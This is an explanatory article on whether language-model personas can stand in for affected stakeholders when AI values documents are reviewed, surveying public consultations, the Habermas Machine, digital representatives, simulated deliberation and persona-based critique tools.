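# Simulated stakeholder critics: can language models stand in for the people affected when AI values are reviewed?

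## What simulated critics are and what they review

A simulated critic is a language model told to object to a draft as a particular person, or a particular kind of person, would. The drafts are values documents, which set out the values or principles a developer wants an AI system to follow. Examples include Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec and Microsoft's draft code of conduct. A small number of people write these documents, but the results affect a very large number of people, called stakeholders. They include people who never use the system, such as a patient whose son asks a chatbot about her treatment. Few stakeholders will ever read a draft, but a language model can produce objections in their name within seconds. It is disputed whether the writers can learn anything true about stakeholders from those objections.

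### Who writes values documents

*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) quotes a minimal definition of a values document from Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of Anthropic's constitution: "a description of the intended values and behavior for an AI system." The paper adds that developers also train models with these texts. The document can guide the choice of training data, the examples used for fine-tuning (further training on selected cases) and the behaviour rewarded. It can then be used to score the trained model. Changing one sentence may therefore alter how a model answers millions of people.

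A values document may also change a model's behaviour less than intended, so anyone who reviews one is reviewing the developer's intentions. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on Anthropic's vision for its model, Claude, but concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits the same about its own models.

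The two best-known documents are open to different kinds of objection. Anthropic's is philosophical and explains at length what honesty is and why it matters, so a critic would mostly be arguing with its reasoning. McMullan and Frazier compare OpenAI's Model Spec to case law because it pairs principles with sample prompts and with answers that OpenAI would and would not allow. A critic can object to a specific answer. Since October 29, 2026, OpenAI has organised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

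Anthropic employees do most of the writing. Askell and colleagues list five people at Anthropic and "several Claude models" as authors, and thank external reviewers. The outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for input. So language models already help with drafting, but none of these accounts describes Claude playing the part of someone the document affects.

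Microsoft followed a similar process but consulted somewhat more widely. It worked on its draft code of conduct for five to six months, consulted experts, and in September 2026 asked the public for comments over six weeks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It left some questions open, including how an AI should deal with someone in a sensitive state. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide models from 2027 on.

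McMullan and Frazier point out that no democratic process shows that the people governed by an AI constitution consent to it, and that no independent body settles disputes over what it means.

### How real people have reviewed them

Collective Constitutional AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, is the best-documented early attempt to let the public write such a text. The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 initial statements and required each person to cast 30 votes before adding one. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast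 38,252 votes.

The organisers then had to get from a heap of statements to a constitution. Moderation cut the heap to 275. Most of what they removed was duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or off the subject, but they also struck out "The AI should report illegal activity", on the ground that the model could not do so. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement *s*, Huang and colleagues calculated a score that they call group-aware consensus:

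GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Multiplying them lowers the score of a statement that one group dislikes, however popular it is with the other. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree, the score is 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, the level that yielded 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic was then using. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off.

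Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that public input can go into a model without damaging it. But the method has an obvious gap as a way of reviewing a draft, because the score favors common ground. A statement that one group strongly opposes drops out, along with the reasons for the opposition, unless somebody has put those reasons into a statement that the other group also likes.

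For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explain their rankings. OpenAI also had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants never reviewed themselves, and compared the two sets of rankings. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

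The 80% measures how often people agreed with one model's reading of the Spec on prompts OpenAI had picked, not whether they approved of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have read the text differently. The next stage, in which a researcher and an automated process turned disagreements into proposed amendments, was even less reliable. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected others, but never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

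The latest outside consultation on Claude's constitution used conversations instead of a questionnaire. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes dialogues with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, among them clergy, ethicists and other scholars. Anthropic also plans to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions. Anthropic hopes the talks might inform the constitution but does not list any clause that they have changed. They did produce an idea that a questionnaire probably would not have. After a session on how a mentor can act as an external conscience, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Some of that drop may come from the pause rather than the reminder. The participants were mostly people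 who think about ethics for a living, and they cannot be assumed to speak for their wider communities.

Anyone else can write in without a personal invitation. Anthropic said it hoped for an outside community of critics, and Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues responded for the Integrity Institute in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommending that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. OpenAI is also asking the public where they disagree with the October Spec. These open invitations reach people with the time and confidence to read a long technical document, which leaves out most patients and their relatives.

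### How to make a simulated critic

The usual method is persona prompting. A persona is a description of the person or group the model should speak as. It can be one line, such as "a retired nurse in Manila, Catholic, caring for her husband", or a full interview transcript. The developer gives the model the persona and the draft and asks for objections, and may also ask it to name the exact words at fault and the people they would hurt. The developer then decides whether each objection has merit and either rewrites the clause or leaves it alone. The new wording can go back to the same critic. For a panel, the developer repeats the process with other personas.

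A dozen simulated critics are usually a dozen runs of the same model. No actual nurse contributes to the "nurse in Manila" critic's comments on the draft, which come from the description given to the model or from its training text.

Take an invented clause, which comes from no company's document:

> When relatives disagree with a patient, the assistant supports the patient's own choice.

Most readers in, say, a London hospital would approve it without much thought. It also resembles real guidance, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". But in the invented case the patient may not be the user. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties, whose interests it should only weigh. If the son is the one typing, his mother is a third party, even though the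 conversation is about her body.

Here are three objections that simulated critics might produce. They are illustrations, and nobody should take them as findings about any group.

A critic speaking as the eldest son in a family that makes medical decisions together might object that the clause turns relatives into opponents. He might say that his mother expects her children to deal with the doctors and would feel abandoned if an AI insisted that she choose alone.

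A critic whose religion teaches that people's lives are not theirs to give up might object to the word "supports", because an assistant can accept a patient's refusal of treatment without supporting it.

The father's choice to come home also affects the job and nights of the daughter who would nurse him, but the clause gives her no standing.

A developer who took these criticisms seriously might write: "When relatives disagree with a patient who is able to decide, the assistant helps the patient to state a choice, including a choice to leave the matter to the family." This answers the son's criticism and partly answers the religious critic's, but it doesn't address the daughter's. Perhaps it shouldn't, but someone at the company now has to make that decision deliberately, whereas before it would have happened by oversight.

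### Whom a stand-in speaks for

All three of those critics are group personas, defined by membership of a group and not based on any real individual. If the eldest son's objection is wrong about such families, no particular son can complain, so the only way to check it is to ask a sample of real eldest sons from them.

A developer can instead model one real person, by giving the system that person's interview, survey answers or writings and asking what they would object to. The developer can check the answer directly by asking the person the same question. A developer can also model someone without their knowledge.

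An authorised agent speaks for a named person who has been interviewed, has agreed to the arrangement and can correct what the agent says. An unauthorised model of the same person may use identical software and be at least as accurate. Their agreement gives the agent permission to speak for them, and gives the person standing to reject statements that don't reflect their views.

Some consultations use language models without simulating the people consulted. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a model interviewed Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements for a group of real people to consider.

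### What a stand-in is for

Developers might want a panel of simulated critics to do three things. The first, argument surfacing, is to find objections that the writers have missed, so that people can weigh them on their merits. The second, population simulation, is to estimate how many people hold an objection or would come to hold it. The third is to give or withhold assent, so that the developer can claim that the affected people or their representatives have accepted the draft.

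Success at one of these jobs is not evidence of success at another. Suppose that 15 of 20 simulated critics raise the eldest son's objection to the patient clause. If real families raise it too, the panel has found a real objection. But the 15 in 20 figure can't be used to estimate how common the objection is, because the developer chose the 20 descriptions. A panel could also predict to the percentage point how many people in a country would accept the clause and never raise the daughter's complaint, since it can predict whether people will accept a clause without giving their reasons.

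Simulated critics are even less able to supply assent, because a perfect forecast that a woman would agree to something is not her agreement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's new Spec saying that GPT may help users reflect but must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision already made. The passage concerns a single user who, for instance, has an angry email to send. It is hard to see why the rule should weaken when the prediction covers a whole population and the decision is about the document itself.

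Real consultations have the same limits. Anthropic's dialogues could turn up considerations but could not show how many people share them. OpenAI's survey collected both rankings and reasons, but it did not obtain anyone's agreement to the amendments that followed.

There are four views of simulated critics. The most ambitious is that simulated people can do the reviewing if they are accurate enough. A more cautious view is that personas can suggest objections for people to judge, with no claim about how many others agree. A third is that a model may speak only for someone who has authorised it. The last is that affected people must take part themselves, partly because a review is supposed to give them a say as well as collect information from them.

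## The case for simulated people as full stand-ins

The argument for letting simulated people do the whole review starts from the fact that consulting real people is slow and expensive. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Critics of the old rules thought they might discriminate against the elderly and overlook how urgently some patients needed a transplant. Patients, doctors and advocates debated the changes over many rounds of public consultation and settled on a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years.

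Few consultations take that long, but even a short one is expensive. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, estimated that one reasonably representative panel would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A developer might pay that once to have the public write a constitution, but no developer could pay it for each of the millions of judgements that go into training a model on the constitution, or every time an editor changes a word of the patient clause.

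The rest of the argument is that a review exists to inform the draft, so it doesn't matter where the answers come from. If a model of a particular woman objects to and accepts the same clauses she would, a developer learns from the model what they would have learned from her. On this view, the only open question is how accurate the models are, which engineers can work to improve.

Simulation also seems to offer a way out of what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. As Tessler and colleagues explain it, a democratic process should weigh everyone's voice equally, include as many people as possible and get them to think the question through, but these goals conflict. A mass vote includes everyone equally but involves no discussion, while a structured discussion is hard to extend beyond a small group. With simulated people, everyone could have a stand-in with an equal vote,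 and the stand-ins could discuss the question for as long as needed.

A simulated panel can be worth having even if it is worse than a real one. Leike pointed out that technology companies mostly settle these questions by themselves, so the realistic alternative is often a few employees deciding in a meeting.

This argument is strong, but the researchers whose work best supports it don't go as far. Leike wanted real people involved in every important decision and offered simulation as a low-cost approximation for the rest. The work does show how much of a panel's role models could take over, from casting people's votes to writing their critiques to holding the whole discussion.

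### Simulated votes

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine replaces the least. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it to help small groups write a joint statement on a political question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. A round goes like this:

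1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A large language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, called a personalised reward model, reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16.
4. The Schulze method, a rule for counting ranked votes, picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The machine repeats the drafting and counting to get several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and a real count picks one.
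6. The participants write critiques of that statement. The machine drafts and selects revised statements in the same way, and the participants vote again.

People write the opinions and critiques and cast the final votes. The machine simulates only the votes that decide which drafts the group sees.

The researchers predicted rankings instead of scores because scores treat one person's "strongly agree" as equal to another's and reward people who exaggerate. A ranking records only the order in which a person prefers the statements. An earlier version of the system, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), combined scores for how much each person would like a statement. The developers could count everyone's score equally or consider only the unhappiest person's.

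Tessler and colleagues tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups each had a human mediator, picked at random from the participants and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators', but saw no difference in how fairly both summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

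The machine also increased agreement within groups. In the first of three main cohorts, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and it rose similarly in the other two. Agreement did not change in a comparison cohort whose members read each other's opinions without mediation. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population.

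When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, the simulated votes (the predicted rankings and the count) contributed the most to producing popular statements, according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. This is the best evidence that a model can usefully vote in someone's place.

Another experiment shows that the machine's statements still benefited from people's critiques. Everyone in 50 groups wrote critiques, then ranked revised statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They preferred the statements that drew on the critiques, even after the researchers allowed for length. The critiques must therefore have contained something useful that the machine could not infer from the opinions. They also helped people in the minority, who held 29% of the opinions on average. By the researchers' analysis of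 the text, minority views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

The researchers also prompted a general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to predict the rankings. It did worse than their own reward model, which was older and far smaller, at 1.4 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about how today's models would do. But the explanation is still relevant. The small model had learned from rankings that thousands of real people had made of real statements, and a developer who prompts a persona to judge a values document usually has no such data.

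The method still takes up people's time, which is the problem the argument began with. The machine writes a statement in seconds, where a human mediator took several minutes, but participants still spend about 15 minutes on each question. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the same method could make real panels much bigger. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine could look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Nobody has shown that this works, and the researchers worry that statements written for very large groups might be short and bland. Even if it does work, a developer with a million questions would still need to replace the participants with simulated people.

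### How one wrong vote can change a clause

A simulated vote has to be right about the individual it replaces, and a small mistake can be enough to change the result. Here is an invented case, in which five people consider three wordings of the patient clause:

> A. When relatives disagree with a patient, the assistant supports the patient's own choice.
>
> B. When relatives disagree with a patient who is able to decide, the assistant helps the patient state a choice, which may be to leave the matter to the family.
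>
> C. When relatives disagree with a patient, the assistant explains what each option would require of the relatives, then supports the patient's choice.

| Person | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Nurse | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Eldest son | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Chaplain | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Daughter who would do the caring | C, B, A | C, A, B |

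The Schulze method compares the wordings two at a time, and a wording that beats each of the others wins. Sometimes no wording does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three wordings, the method then in effect ignores the narrowest of those majorities. Near-copies of a statement also do not split the vote under this method, which matters when one model has written all the candidates.

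B wins under the real rankings, beating A by three votes to two and C by four to one. A wins under the predicted rankings, beating both B and C by three to two. The model predicted all five first choices and 14 of the 15 pairwise preferences (93%) correctly, but its one error changes the winner to A, the original clause, which three of the five people like less than B.

The mistake is understandable. The daughter has written that her family leaves everything to her, so the model predicts that she would dislike a clause about leaving the matter to the family, but she would welcome any wording that gets the family talking.

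Tessler and colleagues discuss errors of this kind at length and are most concerned that they may not be random. A model may be worse at predicting people who write in non-standard English, who struggle to put their views into words, or who come from groups missing from its training data. The count would then favour articulate people even though it treated every predicted vote equally. This bias might not show at all in an average accuracy of 93%.

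They also suggest four remedies. The system could take account of how unsure it is about each person, or use a counting rule that a few wrong votes cannot easily swing. It could also ask a clarifying question when it is unsure, or show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. The first two would work on a panel with no real people. Only the last two would tell the developer what the daughter meant, and she would have to take part.

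In the Habermas Machine, the person herself reads the winning statement, can write a critique of it, and votes on the revision, so she has a good chance of correcting the mistake.

### Simulated critiques

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the Habermas Machine's procedure. People still wrote their own opinions, but a language model wrote the critique that a given person would have written of the machine's draft statement.

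They call such a model a digital representative and consider three standards it might have to meet. The strictest is that the model be a clone, exactly as likely as the person to write any given reply to any draft. This is too strict, because the clause is the same whether the daughter writes "unfair" or "not fair". It can also mislead as a test, because a model that comes close on each reply may drift away from the person over several rounds as small errors build up.

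A looser standard applies to one step of the process at a time. The model passes if replacing the person with it leaves the expected value of the next step unchanged, for every decision procedure and every way of assigning value that the researchers allow. But if they allow every conceivable way of assigning value, some will give "unfair" a higher value than "not fair", and the standard becomes as strict as cloning.

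The standard that Jarrett and colleagues adopt is the loosest and looks only at the end of the process. The model passes if the participants can expect the same payoff from the final outcome as they would have got by taking part themselves. It may phrase things however it likes, provided the phrasing does not affect what the outcome is worth to them. They turn this into a measure called representativity:

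Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π\*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here π\* is the behaviour of the real group, π̃ is the behaviour of the group with models in it, τ is the decision procedure and ω is its outcome. The value function Q gives each participant's payoff from an outcome, and L measures the gap between two sets of payoffs. The score is the largest gap across all the procedures and value functions considered. Despite the measure's name, a lower score is better and zero is perfect. If the stand-ins changed the payoffs by 0.2 under one procedure and by 1.5 under another, the score would be 1.5.

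The data came from the Habermas Machine project and covered 2,290 participants in 1,662 episodes, each of which was one group's discussion of one question. The researchers set aside 330 episodes with 462 participants for testing, and kept those people and their questions out of the training data. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to reproduce the critiques that participants had actually written. Each model received the question, the draft, the person's opinion, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions.

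One of their examples concerns a tax on great wealth. The real participant agreed that there should be some tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The small fine-tuned model generated a reply that agreed and said the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well", praise that would fit almost any draft. The large model's reply also agreed, but it included the participant's objection that the tax should not be so severe that people left the country.

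The large model's success is less impressive than it looks, because the participant introduced the warning with "as I said earlier", so the point was probably already in the written opinion the model had read. Repeating a person's known concerns is useful in a stand-in, but the person might also notice a problem in a new draft that nobody has mentioned yet, which is a different skill.

In the main results, participants' estimated payoffs from the final statements fell significantly when models without fine-tuning wrote the critiques. With the fine-tuned models, they fell little or not at all, even when models replaced every critic in the group. This is the most direct support for the claim that a good enough model yields the same verdict.

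The researchers also had PaLM 2, a much larger language model, compare the final statements with those that came from real critiques. When they replaced one critic, the choice of model hardly mattered. Even the small model without fine-tuning came within 13% of the best possible result. When they replaced every critic, that model fell 30% short of the best possible result, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better.

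The awkward explanation for the single-critic result is that the mediating model, as Jarrett and colleagues observed, tends to disregard critiques that are out of line with the others. Almost any stand-in will therefore do for a person with an unusual objection. A model that never mentioned the daughter's complaint would lead to the same outcome as the daughter herself if the mediator was going to ignore the complaint anyway. Yet for somebody reviewing a values document, that complaint may be the most valuable thing the panel could have produced.

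The measure guards against this in theory, because it is defined by the worst case over many procedures, and some of those would give weight to the daughter's views. But the experiment used only one mediator and one model of people's payoffs, so it could not find the worst case. The payoffs were also predicted, and nobody asked the participants whether they liked the statements that came from the simulated critiques. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest test of a representative and leave it to future work.

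In their comparison, models that knew only a person's demographic profile, such as age, region, religion and past vote, predicted that person's critiques much worse than models that had read the person's own opinions and critiques on other questions. Adding the demographic profile to those writings barely helped. The good results therefore come from models of individuals who had already written several paragraphs for the researchers, and they do not carry over to group personas such as "a retired nurse in Manila", who has written nothing. Only survey tests can show whether such a persona even expresses the typical opinions of its group.

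Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for trying out a decision procedure before real people use it. They say the models are no substitute for human accountability, and that anyone who improves a procedure in simulation must then evaluate it with real people.

### Simulated deliberation

Leike's proposal predates both papers and goes further than either. It imitates the mini-public, a small group of citizens chosen by lot who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision.

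Developers would first collect questions on which reasonable people disagree because they care about different things, such as how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion. They would pay people of varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and would record the discussions. Then they would train a language model to imitate each participant when given a page or two about the person's upbringing, politics, moral convictions and formative experiences. Leike preferred this description to a demographic profile because people with the same profile often disagree, and Jarrett and colleagues' results later supported his choice.

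Many copies of the model, each with a different background, would debate any new question, and the system would combine their conclusions into an answer. Leike estimated that GPT-3.5, a cheap model at the time, produced text for about 1/200 of what a very fast typist on the US minimum wage would cost. At that rate, a dollar would buy tens of hours of discussion.

He imagined a button beside every ChatGPT answer for contesting it. Suppose the son in the patient example pressed it because the assistant had told him to respect his mother's wishes. A simulated panel would debate whether the answer was appropriate, and the son could read the debate or join in. If the panel disagreed with the answer, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into the model's training. Users like him now have no comparable way to challenge a values document, and a debate they can read is easier to dispute than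 a decision made in private.

Much would depend on how the system combined the copies' conclusions. The copies could argue until they reached a compromise, or they could hold a ranked vote, which tends to override a minority with strong feelings. Leike also considered quadratic voting, which lets people put more votes on the questions they care about most, with each extra vote on a question using more of their budget than the last. A simulated daughter could use most of her budget on the patient clause. Real people can undermine this scheme by trading votes, but simulated people can trade only if the developer lets them.

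Developers could also make simulated people more willing to compromise than real ones. Leike listed this as an advantage but conceded that it would make the simulation less faithful. In the review of a draft, it would be a serious fault, because a critic made more agreeable will not raise the objections the developer needs to hear.

He also lists more basic difficulties. Language models pick up harmful stereotypes from their training data. If a decision turns out badly, nobody can be held responsible because no person made it, and the developer can only debug the system. He also thought it was technically hard to make simulated participants learn about a question and change their minds. He was judging the models of 2023, but the Habermas Machine experiments show why this ability matters. Participants said that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds. In the citizens'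 assembly, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. A model that perfectly reproduced each person's starting views would have misrepresented many of those people by the end.

Leike described three ways to evaluate a simulation. The developer can check how well the model predicts people's exact words, though this is weak evidence about their values. The people the model imitates can rate how well it represents them. Or the developer can put the same question to a real panel and compare the decisions. He thought this last method came closest to measuring what matters but was also the most expensive.

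Simulations are cheaper than real panels, but they still depend on them. A few dozen real panels might justify trusting a simulation on a very large number of similar questions, though it is hard to know which questions are similar. Leike expected a simulation to do worse on questions unlike those in its training data and on niche opinions, and a clause new enough to need a review is likely to involve both.

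Leike saw it as a strength that a simulated panel can include people no recruiter could find, such as an Asian trans man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who enjoys Greg Egan's novels. But he also advised developers to keep checking results against real people, and noted that this works only if the simulated backgrounds belong to people who could actually take part. The most unusual simulated participants could therefore add the most to a panel, but they are also the hardest to check against the people they represent.

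### Whether a panel should aim for agreement

A review can also go wrong by aiming for agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the Habermas Machine rests on a very narrow idea of deliberation, with a design that overrates agreement, keeps the participants apart, and leaves them little to do except supply opinions and rate the results. Palomo Hernández adds that the participants did not choose the subject, since a language model generated the questions and the researchers removed the ones likely to provoke offensive comments.

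Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, makes a related complaint in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He thinks that the most valuable part of democracy is having to deal with each other's anger and disagreement, and that the Habermas Machine spares people this. It may produce a statement that everyone can endorse without resolving the underlying conflict. He also faults the researchers for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Tessler and colleagues note that many participants said in surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints, but this is weaker than evidence that they thought better of the people who held them.

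The same worry applies to older tools such as Polis, the voting platform used for Anthropic's public constitution. Connor (2026) argues that its developers have turned consensus from something people reach by talking into a pattern that a computer finds in their votes.

In a values document, this could produce a clause such as "The assistant considers the wishes of patients and relatives with care," which all five people in the patient example might endorse. The clause would score well, but it would hide their objections from the developer and give a model no help when the mother wants one thing and the son another.

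Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe the machine's aim more broadly. They use "common ground" to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement can record that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for the next discussion. People may also accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. Everything the machine writes is a proposal that participants can criticise, revise or reject.

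A developer could answer part of the objection by asking for a statement that records disagreements. In a related approach called generative social choice, a language model writes statements that show the full range of a group's political views. But the researchers trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that as many group members as possible would endorse, so a developer who wanted the disagreements would have to train for a different goal.

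The points about fairness and rejection hold only if real people take part. They can reject a bad compromise because they get to read it, and they can accept an unwelcome result as fair because they went through the process that led to it. If models replace them, a developer can still predict that the daughter would have accepted the clause, but she has had no chance to reject it.

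## The case for personas that suggest missing objections

A developer can use simulated critics to find objections without trying to replace the participants. The writers then judge each objection only on its merits, as they would an anonymous note.

One possible complaint is that the patient clause gives no standing to the daughter who would do the nursing. Anyone can check this by rereading the clause, which mentions a patient and some relatives but not who does the work. The check doesn't depend on whether most such daughters would raise the complaint, or whether any ever has, so a persona quite unlike the rest of its group could be the most useful one on the panel.

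Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) make this argument about questionnaires in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*. In their system, 50 personas answer a draft survey, and a second model reads the reasoning behind their answers to look for faults in the questions. A question that respondents can read in four incompatible ways is a bad question no matter who came up with the readings, so neither the personas nor their answers have to be accurate.

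A researcher who studies women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia tried the system on her survey, which asked people who had just said they owned no phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. A simulated 56-year-old from rural central Ethiopia reasoned that none of the options fitted and chose "No". The researcher recognised the problem at once, because her team had recently found and fixed similar ones in the field. Readers can see that the question is faulty even if they doubt that the persona represents rural Ethiopians.

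The argument is weaker when an objection rests on a claim about people. The eldest son, for instance, predicts that his mother would feel abandoned. If many mothers would feel that way, the clause has a serious fault, but the developer cannot find that out by rereading it. The persona has only supplied a question to put to real families. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) therefore treat argument surfacing and population simulation as separate uses that need different kinds of validation in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*.

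### The Empty Chair study

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried the idea in a live meeting. The title refers to a therapy technique that uses an empty chair to represent an absent person. The two MIT researchers had watched participants in an earlier student assembly struggle to role-play people unlike themselves convincingly, so they built a tool to simulate the missing people.

They used it with 19 undergraduates who met for three days to recommend how their university should meet its climate goals. Members of this citizens' assembly volunteered instead of being chosen by lot. They already cared about sustainability, and none were staff or faculty. The group represented the people affected poorly, so it was a good place to look for missing perspectives.

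The tool ran in a one-hour session in which four small groups prepared questions for a panel of experts:

1. For half an hour, each group talked and drafted questions while the tool transcribed the conversation.
2. GPT-4o read the transcript and a short description of the assembly, then invented three people whose perspectives were missing. Each had a name, a life story and a profile that included income, job, politics and interest in sustainability. The prompt ruled out undergraduates and required at least one person with little interest in the subject.
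3. The students read the biographies aloud and picked one person to hear from.
4. The model wrote what that person disagreed with and found missing from the conversation. The prompt told it not to be overly polite.
5. The students discussed whether to act on these concerns. The facilitator could also have the model write a question for the experts in the person's name, and the group could take it or leave it.

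The model often invented small business owners and university facilities staff. One of these business owners objected that student idealism might overlook economic realities. A student said that the people who run the buildings know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. Two groups put forward questions about the cost to small businesses in wording close to the model's, but the groups rejected most of the questions it wrote.

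In a survey afterwards, the students rated the tool highest for sparking discussion of missing perspectives (average 6.16) and lowest for its questions (5.42), which some found too general or redundant. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to keep the questions "relatively general". One student called the tool's other output "blind spots on demand".

The four facilitators found the tool quick and easy to use, and one thought it had made the students more candid with each other. They were less comfortable with the mixture of realism and fiction, and one suggested presenting the exercise as role-play. One student worried that assemblies would use the tool as a poor substitute for inviting a wider range of people, and proposed dropping the characters and just listing the missing points. Other students liked the biographies because they made the problems feel real. According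 to the abstract of the conference version of *The Empty Chair*, participants also doubted whether models could accurately portray groups that are already underrepresented, which are often the groups missing from the room.

The study is decent evidence that people will take up objections from a simulated stranger. But it had no comparison group, so the students might have done as well if somebody had just asked them who was missing. Their empathy for people who disagreed with them rose, but they had also spent the day in other discussions, which might explain the rise. Fulay and Roy also didn't ask any real business owners or facilities staff whether the personas sounded right. On the modest view, the lack of a comparison group is the bigger problem, because a persona can be useful without being typical.

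In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) compared three equal groups of design students, 45 in total. They asked the students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, one group reviewed their own work, another read written instructions for thinking through conflicts between stakeholders, and the third received eight objections from a model, each on behalf of a particular stakeholder, in two rounds of four.

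Students who heard from the model edited 1.93 ideas on average, compared with 1.60 for those given written instructions and 0.53 for those working unaided. With only 15 students in each group, the difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, so much of the benefit may come from getting people to think about stakeholders at all.

The model offered more specific objections and raised topics that neither of the other groups reached. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After an objection about older residents who might not use smartphones or computers, the student had the chatbot refer people to the city's call centre. Three students changed nothing with the written instructions, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the tensions were.

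### Who gets a chair

Someone has to decide which absent people to simulate. Fulay and Roy let the model make the final choice, but in their prompt they suggested other members of the university and people living nearby.

Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, describe a fuller procedure, designed to help someone choose between drafts of a message. The user describes the situation and the goal. A model lists the key audiences, up to a maximum the user sets, and gives each a weight for its importance. It then writes each audience a profile, which describes the situation from that audience's point of view. The simulated audiences compare the drafts two at a time, and the program adds up the results. In simplified form, the score of a draft *c* is:

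Score(*c*) = Σₐ wₐ × Σ compareₐ(*c*, *c′*)

Here wₐ is the weight of audience *a*, and the second sum runs over every other draft *c′*. The comparison counts as 1 if the audience prefers *c*, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers *c′*. The draft with the highest score wins.

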